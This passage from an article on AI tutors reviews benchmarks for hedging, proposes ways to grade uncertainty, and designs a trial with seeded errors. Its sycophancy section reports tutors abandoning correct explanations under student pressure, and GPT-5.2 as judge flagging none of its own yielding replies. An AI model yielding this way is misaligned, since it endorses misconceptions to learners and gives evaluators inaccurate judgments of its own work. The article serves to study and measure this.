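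A signal can also change what novices accept without clearly improving what they learn, as happened with Li's chatbot, which always sounded unsure. *Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of an undergraduate statistics course, warns that practice scores earned with AI may reflect the AI's help rather than what the student has retained. It recommends keeping some quizzes, written explanations or oral checks free of AI.

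A signal can even do poorly on the first test and pass the third, as the understated probabilities did in the white-blood-cell experiment.

### What tutoring benchmarks reward

Most benchmarks for AI tutors score the tutor's text, so they can cover only the first test. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in teaching English as a second language, such as planning a lesson or advising a learner who panics when speaking. Each task has criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each, and another language model judges whether each criterion is met. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 85.5%.

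Of the 72 criteria tied to particular teaching skills, three come close to rewarding a model for expressing doubt. They cover planning a course, planning a lesson and creating an assessment, and each gives 4 points to a model that notices when it lacks information about the context and states its assumptions. In lesson planning, that is 4 of the 64 points available from skill-specific criteria. None of the eight criteria for explaining a language point mentions uncertainty, so they give a model no extra points for appropriately hedging a doubtful grammar rule.

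The same team describes the gap in *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026). A student who uses the wrong past form of a verb may not know the form, or may have misunderstood the context or overlooked the subject. A tutor that names one cause with certainty could correct something the student already understands. The paper leaves open how an evaluator can distinguish appropriate uncertainty from evasiveness or overconfidence.

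Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, studied 900 conversations between real users and 35 chatbots that university educators had set up. They sorted the chatbots' failures into 29 types. Chatbots skipped a step that the educator required in 53.8% of conversations and gave incorrect content in 10.1%. None of the types covers missing or misplaced hedges. The definition of incorrect content also does not distinguish hedged from unhedged statements, so a well-placed warning would not reduce the number of failures counted against a chatbot.

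Liu and colleagues then wrote extra instructions for the chatbots, including one to state uncertainty when the evidence was insufficient. In a study with 200 college students, 2.1% of conversations had incorrect content with the instructions, compared with 10.3% without them. The chatbots received six sets of instructions at once, so it is unclear whether the one about uncertainty made any difference. The study did not measure learning.

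### How to grade a hedge

A benchmark that rewarded well-placed doubt would need separate judgments of whether a statement is true and how much doubt its wording conveys. Different graders should make these judgments, because a grader who knows a statement is false may read more doubt into it.

A grader should count a hedged wrong statement as an error and give it no credit for accuracy, but should penalize it less than an unhedged one, because the hedge gives the learner a reason to check. If the hedge itself contains a false claim, such as naming two possible countries of birth that are both wrong, the grader should count that as another error.

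When the AI hedges a statement that is correct, a grader should give full credit for accuracy but deduct a little for the learner's time that the hedge takes up. One such hedge is not a mistake, because a grader can judge calibration only over many statements.

The earlier example of 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, shows how such a score could work. Suppose the learner gets 1 penalty point for checking a statement and 5 for believing a false one, and successfully checks every hedged statement. The total is 50 points if the chatbot never hedges, 100 if it hedges every statement, and 27 if it hedges 8 of the wrong statements and 9 of the right ones. If the learner checks only a quarter of the hedged statements and believes the rest, the 27 rises to about 44, so most of the benefit depends on the second test.

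An AI's request for clarification can't be right or wrong, so the grader should judge it by whether the learner's reply would change the explanation. For example, a learner who asks "What does the 95% mean?" might be studying confidence intervals or Bayesian credible intervals, and the correct answers differ. If the learner had asked what a 95% confidence interval is, there would be nothing to clarify. The grader can write down the plausible replies and the correct explanation for each. If the explanations are all the same, the request should count as no answer.

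A clarifying question must also be one the learner can answer. Asking a beginner "Is your interval frequentist or Bayesian?" doesn't help. It is often better for the AI to answer and state its assumption, as in "I'm assuming your course means a confidence interval". The three criteria in L2-Bench reward this.

Learners may also ignore the question. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), Neagu, Wong and colleagues analysed 9,490 tutoring chats and found that students using real chatbots took up the tutor's questions and hints much less than benchmarks assume. A test should therefore check what the chatbot does when the learner doesn't answer. A more common fault may be that the chatbot doesn't ask. The paper cites a 2025 finding that language models are 16 times less likely than people to seek clarification.

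### Tutors that give way to a misconception

A tutor can give a correct explanation and then abandon it when the student objects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) presents EduFrameTrap, a benchmark that measures this. It covers 360 misconceptions in mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each dialogue, the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back and the tutor replies again. Only the tutor's second reply counts towards the score.

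The student pushes back by defending the mistake with advanced terminology that doesn't belong in an introductory lesson (such as relativity in a question about everyday motion), citing an authority ("my notes say I'm right"), or pleading ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"). Combining these three approaches with three levels of assertiveness gives nine dialogues for each misconception and 3,240 in all. The main results come from 2,268 of them.

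GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way to pressure in 14.1% of 4,529 usable replies. Their overall rates were almost identical, but they were vulnerable to different kinds of pressure.

| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced terminology | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The student's assertiveness usually made little difference. The main exception was with advanced terminology, where Claude gave way to the least assertive students 27.0% of the time and to the most assertive 14.3% of the time. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the rates may have changed.

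The replies were hard to grade. The same two models acted as judges and disagreed on 530 replies. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed these themselves and decided that the tutor had given way in 520. As a judge, GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, although the final count found that it had given way in 322. It also missed most of Claude's, so it was probably lenient in general and not just with its own replies.

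The true rate could be higher than 14%. The researchers reviewed 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that the tutor had given way in 10. If that share held for all the replies both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23%, though a sample of 98 leaves a wide margin of error.

All the dialogues include pressure, so the study has no comparison with a student who calmly repeats the misconception. A tutor that had the facts wrong from the start could also fail, and scoring the first reply as well would distinguish it from one that gave in to pressure. The misconceptions came from a language model, and the study did not test whether such replies harm learners, as the paper acknowledges.

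### How to tell honest doubt from yielding

Kasneci and Kasneci define yielding as a tutor endorsing or substantially blurring a misconception because the student has pressed for agreement. They do not count warmth, caution or respect for a teacher's conventions as yielding.

Suppose a student insists that, according to their notes, the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 168 cm and 172 cm. A tutor that replies "You're right, that's a good way to think about it" has given in. An honest reply would keep the correction while admitting that the notes could be right about a different kind of interval: "Your notes may describe a credible interval, in which case that would be correct. For a confidence interval, the 95% describes the method. Which term do your notes use?"

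Many replies are ambiguous, so the wording of one reply may not show whether a tutor's doubt is honest. A better test keeps the topic the same and varies the student's reasons for disagreeing. In the first version, the student only repeats the claim. In the second, the student pleads or cites an authority. In the third, the student gives relevant new information, such as the definition used in the course. In the fourth, the tutor has made a mistake and the student is right. A tutor with honest doubt should change its answer in the last two versions but not in the first two.

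A developer can also compare the tutor's hedge with its measured confidence by repeating the question in new conversations that include any information the student supplied but leave out the pressure. If the model gives the correct interpretation in all ten new conversations but answers "it could be either" after a student's plea, the hedge does not reflect its confidence.

Graders must know whether the student or the chatbot is right before they score how the chatbot responds to pushback. EduWild counts a chatbot as failing if it does not adjust after a student corrects it or pushes back, and its example is a student with a valid complaint. The same rule would reward a chatbot for giving in to a student who has a misconception.

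### How far simulated learners behave like real ones

Researchers often use language models in place of students because recruiting people is slow and expensive. A simulated student is useful for testing signals of doubt only if it holds a misconception and gives it up only for a good reason. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested seven models for this in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*. Each model played a student who had given a wrong answer, then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback only marked the answer wrong.

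The researchers measured how often the simulated student switched to the right answer after each kind ($F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$) and combined the rates in a Selective Flip Score:

$$\text{SFS}=F_T-\tfrac12(F_M+F_G).$$

A student who responds only to relevant feedback would score close to 1. On arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B switched 94% of the time after targeted feedback, 93% after misaligned feedback and 92% after generic feedback, so it scored about 0.01. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.10. The models seem to have treated any correction as a cue to solve the problem properly. The instructions gave them the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made the student's role harder to play.

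If simulated students respond to hedges in the same way, almost any warning, even a blanket disclaimer, will appear to correct a misconception. Further training raised the score by up to 0.56, but a model wrote the training examples, so a high score doesn't prove that the simulated students behave like real ones.

Models also imitate real pupils poorly. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, gave models the start of real online mathematics tutoring sessions and had them write the pupil's next message. When the real pupil had made a mistake, models that had only been told to act like a student made the same mistake 1% to 3% of the time. Small models trained on real sessions did so 5% to 8% of the time, and even a model that had seen a summary of the pupil's behaviour in that session did so only 19% of the time. No method could score 100%, since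 two real pupils would often make different mistakes, but the prompted models also gave too many correct answers.

More capable models may be worse at simulating novices. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones on a Norwegian reading test. The real pupils averaged 68.7%, while the simulated pupils had nearly perfect scores and matched the real ones less closely as the models became more capable. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), trainee teachers complained that a simulated ten-year-old was sometimes "too smart".

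*StudentSim* (2026) tries to make simulated students more like real ones by training each on one real learner's records. But researchers would still need controlled studies with real students to learn whether simulated and real students respond alike to guidance. Until then, developers risk building a tutor that learns tricks that work only on its simulator, a problem *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns about.

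Simulated learners are still useful for finding faults in a tutor. EduFrameTrap, for example, needs only a scripted student who pushes back. But simulated learners can't yet reliably show how much a hedge helps a beginner.

### A trial with real novices

A trial that covers all three tests could teach introductory statistics in ten short lessons over two weeks. Participants should be adults who have never studied statistics and fail a short screening quiz. The quiz should not ask about the misconceptions in the lessons, because that would alert participants to them.

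The researchers would take ten lessons from a current chatbot and have statisticians check every statement, about ten per lesson. They would then write one error for each lesson. Each participant would see only one of these ten errors, chosen at random, and the other nine lessons without their added errors. One lesson in ten is close to the rate in EduWild, where 10.1% of conversations have incorrect content. If the chatbot's own text contains errors, the researchers should leave them in, add fewer of their own, and report the two kinds separately.

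The researchers also need natural errors for the first test. Because the chatbot did not make the seeded errors itself, its repeated answers will often contradict them, and the signal will mark too many of them. The researchers should therefore run the chatbot on several hundred other lessons and measure what share of its natural errors the signal marks. They would then choose the same share of seeded errors at random and mark those.

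Suppose the signal marks 80% of errors and 10% of correct statements, as in the earlier example. Each participant would see about ten marks on correct statements, and four in five would also see the seeded error marked. Researchers would assign participants at random to four groups.

| Group | What learners see |
|---|---|
| No signal | The lesson alone |
| Blanket disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." below every lesson |
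| Targeted hedge | "I'm not sure about this, so look it up" after each marked statement |
| Hedge with a checkable source | The same hedge, with a link to the textbook section that settles the point |

All four groups can open the same textbook, so the last two groups differ only in how easily learners find the right section. Measuring the effect of sources alone would require a fifth group with links but no hedges.

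After each lesson, participants answer questions with the text still on screen. The questions should require them to use a statement, because asking whether it is true would put them on the lookout for mistakes. For sentence 3, the question could be what would happen if 100 researchers each took a sample, and one of the answer options would follow from the misconception. The researchers separately record how often participants accept wrong statements and right ones, and log which pages they open. Two weeks after the last lesson, participants take an unaided test with new questions on every topic.

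#### How many people it needs

For each outcome, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,(V_1+V_2)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the variances in the two groups and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. Comparing three kinds of signal with no signal gives three chances of a false positive. To keep the total risk at 5%, each comparison gets a third of it, so $z_\alpha=2.394$. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, $z_\beta=1.282$. The squared sum is 13.51.

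The first outcome is whether a person accepts the seeded error. Assume that 80% do so without a signal. If a hedge lowers this by 15 points and appears on 80% of the errors, the average fall is 12 points, to 68%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is $p(1-p)$, so

$$n=13.51\times\frac{0.80\times0.20+0.68\times0.32}{0.12^2}\approx 355.$$

The second outcome is how often people reject the ten correct statements that carry hedges. If acceptance of a single error falls by 12 percentage points, that prevents 0.12 false beliefs per person. If a false belief does five times as much harm as rejecting a truth, the benefit disappears once each person rejects 0.6 more correct statements on average, or 6 points across the ten, so the trial has to rule out a rise that large. The working assumptions are a real rise of 3 points, as with the first-person hedges in Kim's medical experiment, and a standard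 deviation of 15 points in people's rejection rates.

The third outcome is whether people correctly answer the delayed question about the topic of their seeded error. The effect here is probably smaller because some people who doubt the false statement never learn the true one.

| Outcome | Assumption | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the seeded error | Falls from 80% to 68% | 355 |
| Rejects hedged right statements | Rises by 3 points, and the trial must rule out 6 | 676 |
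| Answers the delayed question correctly | Rises from 40% to 48% | 1,034 |

The delayed test determines the size of the trial. If 20% of participants drop out, the researchers have to recruit 1,293 people per group, or 5,172 in all, about as many as took part in Warren's experiment.

Seeding two errors per person would make the trial smaller. If a person's two answers have a correlation of 0.2, the number per group falls to $1{,}034\times(1+0.2)/2\approx 620$. But then a fifth of the lessons would contain an error, and participants might become more suspicious than ordinary users.

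#### Debriefing after seeded errors

The delayed test creates an ethical problem because the researchers have to leave a false belief uncorrected for at least two weeks. They can't warn everyone at the start that some lessons contain errors, since that would act as a disclaimer for all four groups. The consent form could instead say that the researchers will explain some details only at the end. An ethics committee would have to approve this, and the trial should exclude anyone who has a statistics exam or needs the material for work before the trial ends.

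The debriefing should immediately follow the delayed test. It should show each participant the false statement they read, the correct version and the reason the false one is tempting. Researchers can then ask a new question to check whether participants have understood, and give another explanation to those who get it wrong. Participants also need to know which hedged statements were right, or they may go on doubting them. People who drop out should get the same corrections by message as soon as they leave.
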